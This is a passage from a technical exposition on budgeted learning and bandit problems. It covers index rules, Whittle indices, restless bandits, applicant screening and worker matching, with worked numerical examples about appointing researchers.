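Weitzman's rule assumes that the head must try an agent before appointing them. If the head may appoint an untried agent, the rule can fail, as Doval showed in 2018. Suppose the fallback is worth only 5 and Y has failed. Under the rule, the head then tries X, for an expected 28.5 after the fee. Appointing X untried is worth 30. The trial's only benefit is that the head can take the fallback if X does badly, and a fallback of 5 is too low to justify the fee. With a fallback of 40, being able to appoint an untried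 agent makes no difference, since neither newcomer's expected type is that high.

### One free trial

If trials are instead free but only one is allowed, trying X is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7k, where k is the value of the fallback, and trying Y is worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9k.

| Value of the fallback | Try X | Try Y |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58 | 56 |
| 60 | 72 | 74 |

The head should try X in the first case and Y in the second. An index for X can depend on X's prospects and even on the number of trials left, but not on the value of the fallback, so any index ranks X and Y the same way in both cases. Therefore no index rule can be optimal under a cap, even with one trial, two newcomers and types that a single trial reveals.

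A trial of X improves the appointment by 0.3 × (100 − k) and a trial of Y by 0.1 × (200 − k). These gains are equal at k = 50. As the fallback improves, the gain from X falls three times as fast as the gain from Y, because X is three times as likely to replace the fallback. This did not matter when trials had a price, because the head could still try the second newcomer whenever that was worthwhile. When only one trial is allowed, trying one newcomer rules out trying the other.

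The head could try to imitate the cap by charging for trials. At a price of c per trial, the reservation values are 100 − c/0.3 for X and 200 − c/0.1 for Y, which are equal at c = 15. With a fallback of 40, a price of 17 gives 43.3 for X and 30 for Y, so the head tries X and then stops. With a fallback of 60, a price of 13 gives 56.7 for X and 70 for Y, so the head tries only Y. A suitable shadow price exists in each case, but it must be above 15 when the fallback is 40 and below 15 when the fallback is 60, so the head must know who else is available before setting it.

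The same thing happens with ordinary records of successes and failures. *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (Goel, Khanna and Null, 2008) compares an agent with four successes and three failures to one with 27 successes and 18 failures, both starting from a uniform prior. If these are the only two candidates and one trial is available, the head should try the first, which gives an expected success rate of 0.5981. Trying the second would leave the rate at 0.5957, because that agent would get the post even after a failure. Adding a third candidate with the same record as the second changes the best trial, although the first two records stay the same. Trying the second or third then gives 0.6008, because if the one tried fails, the other gets the post.

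### How close a practical rule can come

Madani, Lizotte and Greiner (2004), in *The Budgeted Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, posed the general version, with any number of agents and a fixed number of trials before a single choice. Their examples include choosing a treatment after a fixed number of clinical trials, and choosing a life partner on a television show. The literature now calls it *budgeted learning*. If θᵢ is the type of agent i and the head has T trials, the aim is to maximise

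E[maxᵢ E(θᵢ | results of the T trials)],

the expected value of the agent who looks best at the end. Extra trials can never lower this value, so the head may as well use them all.

Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, points out that the Gittins index is optimal for a different problem, where the payoffs of the trials count. The index therefore measures how good an agent is to use, which may be a poor guide to how useful a trial would be. Suppose the fallback is worth 110 and the head has ten free trials. At a discount factor of 0.9, the Gittins index is 81.1 for X and 105.3 for Y, so the index rule gives all ten trials to the fallback, whose type the head already knows, even though a single trial of Y would add 0.1 × 90 = 9.

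Dynamic programming is again impractical with many agents, and Guha reports that nobody knows an exact method whose running time is polynomial in the total size of the separate one-agent problems. Madani and his co-authors proved that the problem is NP-hard when trials of different agents have different costs, so an efficient exact method for that case would also yield efficient methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. They did not settle the case of equal costs, which is still open. Researchers have therefore turned to rules that run quickly and guarantee some fraction of the best possible value.

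Guha begins with an easier problem that has an answer at least as high as the true one. The real head makes at most T trials and one appointment. In the relaxed problem, both limits need to hold only on average. The head can then put a price λ on each trial and a price η on the appointment, and plan for each agent separately. An agent whose expected type is now r has a surplus of

G = max{ 0, r − η, −λ + E[G after one more trial] },

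where the three terms stand for dropping the agent, appointing the agent and continuing. For any two prices that are not negative, η + λT plus the sum of the agents' surpluses is an upper bound on what any plan can achieve. The lowest such bound is the value of the relaxed problem.

With a fallback of 40 and one trial, the best prices are η = 40 and λ = 18. Nobody then has a surplus, and the bound is 58, which trying X achieves. With two trials, the best plan tries both newcomers and is worth 72.2, but the bound is 74. The relaxed problem only requires that the number of appointments be at most one on average, so the head can appoint both X and Y in the 3 percent of cases where both are good. The bound therefore includes X's advantage of 60 over the fallback as well as Y's in those cases, which accounts for the gap of 1.8 (3 percent of 60).

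Guha combines the two limits to turn the relaxed solution into a usable rule. The *load* of a one-agent plan is the probability that it ends in an appointment plus its expected number of trials divided by T, and the loads of all the plans may total at most 2. The head ranks the plans by expected payoff per unit of load, highest first, and carries them out one at a time until one ends in an appointment. If the trials run out partway through a plan, the head appoints the agent then on trial. This rule achieves at least (1 − e⁻²)/2, or about 0.43, of the best possible value.

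The proof uses two facts. First, running out of trials partway through a plan loses nothing on average, because an agent's current estimate equals the average estimate after further trials. Second, the chance that earlier plans have used up the post or the trials is at most the expected load they have consumed, so the plans with the best ratio of payoff to load are likely to be started.

The previous best guarantee was 1/3, which Guha and Munagala got by balancing the prices differently. Guha shows that their rule can do no better, using an example with n trials and n agents, each worth 1 with probability 2/n² and about 1/n otherwise. Under the balanced prices, the head appoints the first agent without trying anybody and gets about 1/n, while trying everybody yields about 3/n. An earlier guarantee by Ma, for a more general model, was 4/27, or about 0.15.

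A second rule by Guha comes closer, with a guarantee that approaches 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. It requires independent agents with fixed types, results between 0 and 1, and enough trials that TV is much larger than ln(n/V), where n is the number of agents and V is the value of the relaxed problem. The rule considers only plans that give each agent a limited number of trials. This restriction loses little value, because an agent's average result is close to its true type by the time it reaches the limit, and short plans seldom run into the overall cap. No rule can guarantee more than 0.63 of the relaxed value. If n agents are each worth 1 with probability 1/n and there are n trials, the relaxed value is 1, but the chance that any agent is worth 1 is only about 0.63.

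"Enough trials" can mean a very large number. With ten agents and a relaxed value of 0.5, Guha's formulas guarantee more than 0.43 only after tens of millions of trials. If one trial reveals an agent's type, a little over 100 are enough. Even then, such guarantees are of little use when a good fallback is available. With a fallback of 40 and one trial, appointing the fallback without trying anybody achieves 40/58, or 69 percent, of the best value.

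The guarantees are informative when there are many candidates and none looks good in advance. Suppose 200 applicants are each worth 1 with probability 1/200, and the head has 100 revealing trials. Appointing somebody at random is worth 0.005, and the best plan is worth 0.40. A rule that achieves 0.43 of the best value is then worth at least 0.17.

The decision-maker can also use the prices to decide when to stop. Guha considers a known agent worth 0.6 and 10,000 untried agents, each worth 1 with probability 0.001. Knowing every agent's type would raise the value by about 0.4. But if the decision-maker has 1,000 trials left and may change agents only ten times, the bound shows that further trials can add at most 0.004. One application Guha has in mind is choosing among many candidate AI models with a limited evaluation budget.

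### The ratio index

Goel and colleagues used the same load as Guha in an earlier attempt to find a good index for this problem. They define an agent's *ratio index* as the highest ratio of payoff to load that any plan for that agent alone can achieve. The head gives each trial to the agent with the highest ratio index and, when the trials run out, appoints the agent with the highest expected type. Unlike Guha's prices, the ratio index can be computed without information about the other agents.

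For a newcomer with a revealing trial and a cap of T, the natural plan is to hold the trial and appoint the agent if it succeeds. The expected payoff is ph and the load is p + 1/T, so

ratio index = ph / (p + 1/T),

unless appointing the agent untried gives a higher ratio, as it does when T = 1. With three trials, X ranks just above Y (47.4 against 46.2). With four, Y ranks above X (57.1 against 54.5), because a larger cap makes each trial less costly and favours the long shot. The ratio index is similar to the Gittins index at a discount factor of 1 − 1/T. With ten trials, the ratio indices are 75 and 100, compared with Gittins indices of 81.1 and 105.3.

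Like the Gittins index, the ratio index handles known agents poorly. The fallback's ratio index is its value. With one trial and a fallback of 40, the indices of X and Y are 30 and 20, so the rule as written would use the trial on the fallback and achieve 40 instead of 58. A sensible user would exclude agents about whom there is nothing to learn, but an agent with a very long record causes a milder form of the same problem.

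Goel and colleagues state that their rule achieves at least 0.22 of the best possible value, and that the Gittins rule with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T also achieves some constant fraction. These claims are no longer safe to rely on. Guha notes in a footnote that the preprint of the ratio-index paper was taken down in 2016 after its authors reported a bug. In their withdrawal notice that April, they called the bug substantial and asked readers not to cite the preprint. The conference version still states the guarantees but relies on the withdrawn preprint for several of the lemmas behind them. The proof that no exact index exists is unaffected, because readers can check the arithmetic of the three-agent example by hand.

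### The knowledge gradient and exploration sampling

If no index is exact, the head may prefer a rule that compares the agents directly. The knowledge gradient, which Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed for this kind of selection problem in 2008, gives each agent the score

E[best estimate after a trial of this agent] − best estimate now

and tries the agent with the highest score. For X and Y the scores are 18 and 16 when the fallback is worth 40, and 12 and 14 when it is worth 60. With one free trial the rule is therefore always right, because it takes into account exactly what an index leaves out.

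With more trials, the score can overlook a good candidate, as Edwards and colleagues found in the setting where every result counts. Suppose a veteran is known to succeed 70 percent of the time, and a newcomer's type has a uniform prior. One success would raise the newcomer's expected type only to 0.67, so one trial could not change the appointment, and the score is zero. Two successes, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the expected type to 0.75. Two trials are therefore worth 0.05/3 = 0.017, and a very long series would be worth 0.045.

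Kasy and Sautmann (2019), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, consider a government or charity that tests several versions of a programme in successive waves and then adopts one for a much larger population. Their method, *exploration sampling*, starts from the probability p that each version is the best, given the results so far. Thompson sampling would give each version a share p of the next wave, whereas exploration sampling makes the shares proportional to p(1 − p). If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the shares become 48, 38 and 14 percent. No version ever gets more than half of a wave. In a large wave, the shares are the same as those from using Thompson sampling one participant at a time but never assigning the same version twice in a row.

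The adjustment corrects a fault that Thompson sampling has only when the final choice is all that matters. As one version pulls ahead, Thompson sampling gives it nearly every trial. This is good for the participants, but it leaves almost no trials for the closest rivals, and the final choice depends on comparing the leader with them. The chance of adopting the wrong version then falls only as a power of the number of trials, whereas it would fall exponentially if every version kept a fixed share of them.

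According to Kasy and Sautmann's theorem, the best version's share of trials approaches one half under exploration sampling, and the probability of being best falls at the same exponential rate for all the others. They also claim that no method that gives half the trials to the best version can reduce the expected loss faster. Ariu and colleagues disputed this optimality claim in 2021, so the simulations are better evidence for the method.

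Kasy and Sautmann took the success rates and sample sizes from three published field experiments: one on pricing in Zambia, one on seasonal migration in Bangladesh and one on subsidies for malaria treatment. They simulated each experiment 100,000 times per method. The table shows how often each method's final choice was the best option when the trials came in ten waves.

| Experiment | Equal shares | Thompson sampling | Exploration sampling |
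|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 93.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Bangladesh | 74.9% | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| Malaria treatment | 52.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from adapting to earlier results at all, and exploration sampling adds only a little over Thompson sampling. The average loss in the success rate follows a similar pattern, falling in the Zambian case from 0.0051 with equal shares to 0.0013 with Thompson sampling and 0.0008 with exploration sampling. Exploration sampling achieves much of this gain with just two waves, which give a loss of 0.0017.

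The knowledge gradient accounts for how much a trial would improve the appointment, but only one trial ahead. Exploration sampling keeps testing every version that might be best, so it does not stall, but it ignores how much better that version might be. In the example with X and Y, the probabilities of being best are 0.27 for X, 0.10 for Y and 0.63 for the fallback, whether the fallback is worth 40 or 60. Exploration sampling therefore assigns the same shares in both cases, even though the best trial differs. It would also give 45 percent of the trials to the fallback, so a user should leave out options whose value is already certain. Kasy and Sautmann describe the knowledge gradient as a one-step approximation to a variant of their problem, but they did not include it in their simulations, so the simulations don't show which method does better.

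In June and July 2019, an organisation that advises rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha used exploration sampling in a field test to choose among six ways of enrolling farmers by telephone. It made 10,000 calls, mostly in waves of 600. Calling at 10 a.m., with a text message an hour before, had the highest success rate, 19.3 percent, and was used for 3,931 of the calls. Calling in the evening without a text message had the lowest, 14.5 percent, and was used for 366. At the end, the probability that the leading method was really the best was 75 percent.

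The overall success rate during the experiment was 18.0 percent, compared with an estimated 17.2 percent had each method received the same number of calls. The trial shows that the procedure is practical, but not that it led to a better choice than an ordinary experiment would have, because Kasy and Sautmann did not run one alongside it.

### Learning about one agent while using another

An appointment may be reversible, and the search may continue after the post is filled. The head might employ one researcher while checking the work of another, just as an investor can study companies whose shares she does not own. Payoffs now count from the start and come from the agent in use, but the information can come from a different agent. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) analyse this case for two agents in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*.

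In their model, each agent is good or bad. A good agent yields a steady payoff while in use, and a bad one yields nothing. The decision-maker uses one agent at a time and divides a fixed amount of attention between the two agents. Attention to an agent produces news that reveals its type, which arrives at random at a rate λ. Using an agent reveals nothing about its type, as when the effects of a policy take years to appear.

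Since using an agent then teaches the decision-maker nothing, the myopic rule is optimal for choosing whom to use, and the expected payoff serves as the index. Choosing whom to learn about is harder. Suppose X and Y now yield 100 and 200 per unit of time if good, with the same probabilities as before (0.3 and 0.1) and no fallback. The head uses X, whose expected payoff is 30, against 20 for Y. News about X would change that choice only if it is bad, which has a probability of 0.7. The head would then switch to Y and gain 20, so the expected gain from the news is 14. News about Y would change the choice only if it is good, which has a probability of 0.1. The head would then gain 200 − 30 = 170, so the expected gain is 17. If news about both arrives equally fast, the head should use X and learn about Y.

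Lizzeri and colleagues prove that this comparison gives the optimal policy when good and bad news arrive at the same rate. If x is the agent in use and y the other, with probabilities p and payoffs R, the head should learn about x when

λₓ(1 − pₓ) > λᵧ(1 − pₓRₓ/Rᵧ)

and about y when the inequality is reversed. If Rᵧ is below pₓRₓ, the right-hand side counts as zero, since even good news about y would not lead the head to switch. The discount rate does not appear. If the head could learn only through use, it would matter a great deal, because a patient head would start with Y and an impatient one with X.

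The formula also shows why no index can determine which agent to learn about. Lizzeri and colleagues prove this with three agents whom any index would have to rank in a circle. X and Y can be two of them. The third, Z, yields 28 with probability 0.75, for an expected payoff of 21, and news about Z arrives four times as fast as news about X or Y. The table gives the expected gain from learning per unit of time, with λ = 1 for X and Y.

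| Agents available | Agent in use | Gain from learning about each | Learn about |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | X: 14, Y: 17 | Y |
| X and Z | X | X: 14.7, Z: 0 | X |
| Y and Z | Z | Y: 17.9, Z: 20 | Z |

An index would have to rank Y above X, X above Z and Z above Y, which is impossible. Z is not worth learning about when the alternative is X, because even a good Z yields less than the 30 expected from X. When the alternative is Y, Z is the agent in use, and the head wants to find out quickly if Z is bad.

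No index describes the optimal policy, but it is simple to follow because the head seldom changes which agent to study. When good and bad news arrive equally fast, the absence of news is uninformative, so the head keeps studying the same agent until news comes. When good news arrives faster, the absence of news makes the head more pessimistic about the agent under study. If that agent is not the one in use, the head has even less reason to start using them and continues studying them as before. If that agent is the one in use, the other may eventually look as good, and the head may then switch attention once. When bad news arrives faster, the absence of news makes the head more optimistic about the agent under study. The head may start by studying the agent with the lower potential payoff, but if no news comes, the head will eventually switch to the one with the higher potential payoff and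 stay there.

In all three cases, the decision-maker redirects attention at most once before any news arrives. In the standard problem, where the decision-maker learns about an agent only by using it, attention can switch repeatedly. If good news arrives faster than bad news, the agent in use looks worse the longer no news comes. Once the two Gittins indices are equal, the decision-maker alternates between the agents until news arrives. Good news about either agent ends the search, even if the other is better. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that if at least some attention can go to the agent not in use, the decision-maker uses the best agent in the long run.

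They also find that separating learning from use helps moderately patient decision-makers most. Suppose the head has only X and a known agent who yields 40, and good and bad news arrive at the same rate λ. If the discount rate equals λ, a head who can learn only through use should use X, for an average discounted payoff of 44. A head who can study X while using the known agent gets 49. With a discount rate nine times lower, the payoffs are 55.2 and 56.2. The gap is only 1 because the period of learning is a small part of the total. With a discount rate nine times higher, the payoffs are 40 and 41.8, and the gap is only 1.8 because the news comes too late to matter much.

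## Several trials at once, and agents who change while they wait

Suppose the laboratory gets a second instrument, so the head can fill two slots a month, though no researcher can use both at once. A and B each have one experiment left, which will yield 10. C has two left, which will yield 9 each. After that, all three yield nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The Gittins indices are 10 for A and B and 9 for C, so a head who always takes the two highest starts with A and B and leaves C to work alone for the next two months. The discounted total is

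10 + 10 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 9 = 35.39.

If the head starts with A and C instead, B and C can work in the second month, for a total of

(10 + 9) + 0.9 × (10 + 9) = 36.1.

An index gives the best average payoff per trial, but with two instruments the number of months an agent needs also matters. C's experiments have to run one after another, so starting C late leaves one instrument idle for two months.

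At a discount factor of β, the index rule falls short of the better plan by (1 − β)(9β − 1). The shortfall is 0.71 at β = 0.9 but only 0.08 at β = 0.99, because a month's delay hardly matters to a patient head. In *Index-based policies for discounted multi-armed bandits on parallel machines*, Glazebrook and Wilkinson prove more generally that the loss from their policies is at most proportional to the discount rate as that rate becomes small. Most of these policies assign each agent to one machine at the start, and each machine then handles its own agents in the best order. In the example, putting A and B on one instrument and C on the other gives the full 36.1.

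Pandelis and Teneketzis (1999), in *On the optimality of the Gittins index rule for multi-armed bandits*, found a condition under which giving the trials to the agents with the highest indices is exactly optimal. As *Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2008) states it, whenever one agent's index is higher than another's, the higher index multiplied by 1 − β must still exceed the lower. This must hold for the agents' starting indices and for the lower levels they later fall to. At β = 0.9, the higher index must therefore be more than ten times the lower.

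Postponing a trial worth ν by one month loses (1 − β)ν. Starting a lower-ranked agent with index μ a month sooner gains at most μ, even if that agent would go on yielding μ forever. So if (1 − β)ν is larger than μ, letting the lower-ranked agent go first is never worthwhile.

For A, B and C, the condition requires 10(1 − β) > 9, so β must be below 0.1. The index rule remains correct up to β = 1/9, which fits Pandelis and Teneketzis's finding that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A pool of identical newcomers with revealing trials meets the condition at any discount factor, because a newcomer's index falls only if the trial fails, and then it falls to zero. Adding a veteran usually violates the condition. At β = 0.95, the newcomer's index of 0.896 would have to be more than 20 times the veteran's index of 0.85.

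### Replacing the limit with a charge

In 1988 Whittle proposed an index for problems with several slots and agents who change while they wait, including agents who are sometimes away. Suppose there are N agents and M slots a month. Whittle loosened the limit on trials, requiring only that they average M a month over the long run, so the head could run more in one month and fewer in another. As in the relaxed problem for a single appointment, the best payoff under the looser limit is an upper bound on what the head can achieve under the actual one.

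He then replaced the average limit with a charge of λ for each trial. The head will want more than M trials a month if λ is too low, and fewer if it is too high. At the right λ, the head chooses M on average even without the limit, and λ is then the shadow price of a slot.

The agents affect one another only by competing for slots, so the head can then plan for each one separately, maximising the long-run average of that agent's payoffs minus a charge of λ for every trial. An agent's *Whittle index* in a given state is the charge at which trying the agent and letting the agent wait are equally good. Under the real limit, the head gives each month's slots to the M agents with the highest indices.

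Suppose a researcher yields 10 in a month when fresh and 4 when tired. A month on the instrument leaves the researcher tired, and a month off restores them. At a charge of λ per month of use, using the researcher every month yields 4 − λ on average, and using them every other month yields (10 − λ)/2. The two are equal at λ = −2, so the tired researcher's index is −2, while the fresh researcher's is 10. A tired researcher should therefore rest even if the slot stays empty, because 10 every other month averages 5, which is better than 4 every month. If a veteran who yields 3 a month is also available, the index rule alternates between the two and averages 6.5, while the myopic rule keeps using the tired researcher and averages 4.

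If agents do not change while they wait, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index, because letting an agent wait is then the same as retiring, and the charge at which a first trial is just worthwhile is the fair charge in Weber's proof. Whittle's rule is therefore optimal under discounting when there is one slot, but with two slots it is the rule that lost 0.71 in the example.

### Agents without an index

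The definition assumes that a higher charge never makes a trial more attractive. An agent is *indexable* if the set of states in which it is best to wait only grows as the charge λ rises, from no states to all of them. Each state then has a single charge at which the decision changes.

Some agents are not indexable. Suppose a researcher has a sample that can be measured now, using one slot, for a result worth 6. If the sample ages for a month, measuring it takes two slots but gives a result worth 9. With a charge of λ per slot and no discounting, measuring now is worth 6 − λ, and waiting is worth 9 − 2λ, or 0 if the head later decides not to measure. The head should wait if λ is below 3, measure now if it is between 3 and 6, and do nothing if it is above 6. The decision changes at two different charges, so neither can serve as the index. This happens because using a slot now can save slots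 later.

Whittle wanted simple sufficient conditions for indexability but wrote that none were known. Researchers usually check each model separately. They show that the best plan for one agent has a simple form, such as trying the agent whenever its state is above some threshold, and that the threshold moves in one direction as the charge rises. Niño-Mora observes that many applied papers assume the simple form without proving it. He has developed general conditions that a user can test numerically or prove. If an agent meets them, the same calculation produces the index.

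Even when every agent has an index, the index rule is generally only an approximation, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone will find an efficient exact method. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem with restless agents is PSPACE-hard, even when agents change state deterministically. An efficient method would give an efficient solution to every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. These include every problem in NP, so the result is stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Approximation is easier, and Niño-Mora credits Guha and co-authors with the first rules that guarantee a constant fraction of the best average payoff. For one class of agents, whose state the decision-maker sees only by trying them, the fraction is just under a half.

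### Large populations

Whittle conjectured that if N and M grow in a fixed ratio and the mix of different kinds of agents stays the same, the average payoff per agent under his rule approaches the best possible. The plan for the looser limit uses M slots on average, and chance makes the actual number differ from M by an amount of order √N. As a share of M, that difference shrinks towards zero, so the head seldom has to depart from the plan.

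Weber and Weiss showed in 1990 that this is guaranteed only under a further condition. In a very large population, the share of agents in each state follows an almost predictable path under the index rule. The condition, known as a global attractor, is that this path leads to the same final mix whatever the starting shares. If the shares cycle instead, the rule can fall short of the upper bound no matter how many agents there are.

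Later work has proved a stronger result under weaker requirements. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) describes how researchers obtained a priority order directly from the solution of the relaxed problem, which removes the need for indexability. The gap between such rules and the optimum shrinks exponentially as the population grows if three conditions hold: each agent's process must eventually stop depending on its starting state and must not cycle, the global attractor must exist, and the relaxed solution must not fall exactly on the boundary between two priority levels.

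The global attractor condition is hard to verify, and other rules don't need it. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) describes policies that follow the predictable path of a very large population and approach the optimum in general, though they require more computation than Whittle indices. Most of the theory also assumes a population made up of many copies of a few kinds of agent. The 2025 paper instead allows every agent to be different. Its method plans some periods ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the new situation. All of these results concern large populations, so they offer little assurance to a head with two instruments and six researchers.

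### Choosing whom to interview

Whittle's single charge is constant over time, which suits a process that runs forever. Brown and Smith (2020), in *Index Policies and Performance Bounds for Dynamic Selection Problems*, study a fixed number of periods and let the charge vary between periods.

This repairs the example with A, B and C. Suppose a slot carries a charge of 1 in the first month and nothing afterwards. After the charge, A and B are each worth 9 in either month, while C is worth 16.1 if it starts at once and 15.39 if it starts a month late. C should therefore start immediately, and the head is indifferent about when to use A and B. Adding the charges for the two first-month slots gives an upper bound of 9 + 9 + 16.1 + 2 = 36.1. The better plan achieves this, so no plan can beat it. Somebody still has to break the tie between A and B, because if both went in the first month there would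 be three researchers for two instruments.

Ties matter a great deal in Brown and Smith's model of applicant screening. A college has four rounds of screening, in each of which it can screen a quarter of its applicants, and it can then admit a quarter of them. An applicant's quality has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and a screening gives a thumbs up with probability equal to that quality. Only the quality of the admitted applicants counts. The college has exactly enough screenings to see everyone once, but it can instead see some applicants twice and others not at all.

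The best charges are 0.0333 for a screening and 0.60 for a place. An unscreened applicant has an expected quality of 0.5 and is not worth a place. A thumbs up, with probability 1/2, would raise the expected quality to 0.667, a surplus of 0.0667 over the charge for a place, so the screening is worth 0.0333. An applicant who already has one thumbs up has that surplus of 0.0667. A second thumbs up, with probability 2/3, would raise it to 0.15, and a thumbs down would reduce it to zero. The expected surplus after the second screening is therefore 0.1, which is 0.0333 more than the applicant has now. The index ranks the two applicants equally, and screening either one is worth exactly the charge.

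In the relaxed solution, the college never screens 30 percent of the applicants and screens 10 percent once. It screens the other 60 percent and gives a second screening to those who do well. Of the applicants it admits, 80 percent got two thumbs up and 20 percent got one in their only screening. The average expected quality of those admitted is 0.7333.

The table compares other ways of choosing whom to screen when the pool is very large. Brown and Smith report the first and last values, and the other two follow from the same set-up.

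| Who gets the screenings | Expected quality per place |
|---|---|
| Everyone once | 0.667 |
| Applicants chosen at random in each round | 0.697 |
| Anyone with one thumbs up first, then new applicants | 0.729 |
| The mixture above | 0.733 |

Breaking every tie in favour of unscreened applicants produces the worst result in the table. Half the pool then has one thumbs up, and the college has to choose among them with nothing to tell them apart. Always following up a first success is much better, but it leaves too many first screenings to the last round, when there is no time for a second screening. The best mixture screens only new applicants in the first two rounds.

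The standard Whittle index is zero for every applicant in every screening round, so the rule screens at random. This happens because the index uses the same charge for screenings and places. At a charge of zero, the college would admit everybody, so screening could not change any decision and would be worth zero, the same as the charge. Brown and Smith write that this failure surprised them at first.

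They prove that, for a fixed number of periods, the total loss of their own rule grows no faster than the square root of the number of places, so the loss per place goes to zero as the number of places grows. With careless tie-breaking, the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of places, and it did in the simulations. Recomputing the charges after every round did not remove the need to break ties well. When each screening gave five independent signals instead of one, ties were less common and mattered less, and screening everyone once was better than screening at random.

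The guarantee is weak for small pools because its constant roughly doubles with each extra period. With five periods, it is uninformative unless there are a few thousand places. The simulations are more encouraging. In another of Brown and Smith's examples, a shop learns which products sell by displaying them, and every sale counts toward the total. With 16,384 products and eight periods, their rule earned $579,348 on average, $6 below the upper bound. With 40 periods, their indices took about 45 minutes to compute, while the Whittle indices took ten and a half days.

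As with a single appointee, the right charges depend on who else is in the pool, but once they are set, the college can score each applicant separately.

### Workers who are learned about on scarce jobs

When slots differ, some may be scarcer than others. *Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2017) considers a platform that assigns jobs to workers. New workers arrive all the time, and each does N jobs before leaving. The platform knows each job's kind and how likely each type of worker is to succeed at it, but not a new worker's type. Each worker is thus a separate learning problem, with the kinds of job as the options. The problems are connected because the supply of each kind of job is limited.

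Johari and his co-authors give an example with easy and hard jobs, and workers who are experts or novices. Suppose experts succeed at 90 percent of easy jobs and 80 percent of hard ones, novices succeed at 80 percent of easy jobs and 20 percent of hard ones, and hard jobs are plentiful. An easy job's shadow price is how many more successes there would be in total with one more easy job. The table shows this price at three levels of supply, and the loss per job, after allowing for the price, from assigning each type of worker to the job shown.

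| Supply of easy jobs | Price of an easy job | Novice on a hard job | Expert on an easy job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the novices could do | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Enough for the novices but not for everyone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Enough for everyone | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

If there are enough easy jobs for everyone, all workers should do them and the platform has no reason to learn their types. With a middling supply, some experts have to do easy jobs anyway, so mistaking an expert for a novice does no harm. But treating a novice as an expert loses 0.5 on every later job, so the platform should be nearly certain before it does so. If easy jobs are very scarce, the harmful mistake is treating an expert as a novice. The price therefore determines whose type is worth learning and how sure the platform has to be.

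Johari and colleagues turn this into a two-phase policy. The platform subtracts the shadow price from the payoff of each kind of job and gives a new worker jobs that balance learning against these adjusted payoffs. Once it is sure enough of the worker's type, it assigns the worker to the best job for the type it has inferred. Each decision depends only on that worker's record and on prices common to all workers. As in the screening problem, the platform must break ties carefully. With a middling supply, experts do equally well at either kind of job after the price, but there would not be enough easy jobs if the platform gave them to every expert.

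How much the platform loses by not knowing workers' types depends on whether workers can reveal them while doing the right jobs. They can when the supply of easy jobs is moderate, because giving an expert hard jobs loses nothing and soon shows that the worker is an expert. In another of the paper's examples, workers may be good or bad at programming and at graphic design, and design jobs should go only to good designers who are bad at programming. The platform can identify these workers only by giving good designers programming jobs, which wastes the time of those who are bad at programming. When learning conflicts with assigning the right jobs in this way, the average loss per job is at least about C(log N)/N under any policy, where C depends on the market, and the two-phase policy achieves this bound. When there is no such conflict, C is zero and the loss is at most of the order of (log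 log N)/N.

These results apply to very large markets in which each worker does many jobs. For shorter careers, the paper offers a simpler heuristic, which did well in simulations. The model also assumes that the platform controls every match and that workers do not act strategically.

### Trials that use different amounts of a resource

In *bandits with knapsacks* problems, trials use up a limited stock. For example, a seller with a fixed number of goods may try different prices, and each sale leaves one fewer item for later customers. The best choice then depends on the payoff per unit of resource used, so an agent with a lower payoff may be preferable if its trials use fewer resources. Johari and colleagues explain that the knapsack model describes a single learning problem with a fixed length, whereas their platform has a steady stream of workers to learn about and a fresh supply of jobs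 in every period.

A budget may also be renewed each period. *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Class of Multiarmed Bandits* (Glazebrook and Minty, 2009) defines an index for this case as the fair charge per unit of resource. If every trial uses one unit and there are no switching costs, this is the Gittins index. Adding agents in descending order of the index can waste part of the budget. Suppose an instrument is available for ten hours. One researcher has an index of 3 per hour and needs six hours. Two others each have an index of 2.9 per hour and need five hours. Choosing the first researcher gives a total of 18 and leaves four hours that nobody can use, while choosing the other two gives 29. Glazebrook and Minty therefore also propose choosing the set of agents that maximises the sum of index times resource used, and this version performed strongly in their numerical tests.

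*Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits* (2019) treats a similar problem without a prior. Each agent has a cost, and the decision-maker may try several at once as long as expected spending stays within each period's budget. A variant of Thompson sampling and a variant of an upper confidence bound rule achieve the lowest possible long-run regret, including the constant factor.

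A limit on the total can be harder to handle than a limit per period. Yan (2025), in *Response-Adaptive Resource Allocation With Many Treatments*, divides a resource among many treatments over two periods, using charges as Brown and Smith do. When each trial either succeeds or fails, the guaranteed bound on relative loss shrinks as N^(−1/2) with a limit per period, where N is the scale of the problem, but only as N^(−1/3) with a limit on the total. With normally distributed results, it shrinks as 1/log N under both kinds of limit, so squaring N only halves it.

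### Results that arrive late

An agent whose type is fixed can still be restless in the formal sense if results take time to arrive. Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, point out that delays violate the usual theory's assumption that a trial's payoff does not depend on when it takes place. Switching costs also violate this assumption.

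Return to one instrument and the newcomer with p = 0.3, h = 1 and β = 0.95, and suppose the result of a trial arrives only after the following month's slot. A head who kept using the newcomer while waiting would get an expected total of 16.74, less than the 17 from the veteran worth 0.85. But the head can try the newcomer, use the veteran for a month, and come back to the newcomer if the result is good. This is worth

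0.3 + 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.9025 × (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 17) = 17.26,

almost as much as the 17.3 without a delay. Turning to a known agent is no longer a permanent decision, so the retirement argument behind the Gittins index fails. In *Planned Restlessness*, Guha (2026) credits this observation to Eick.

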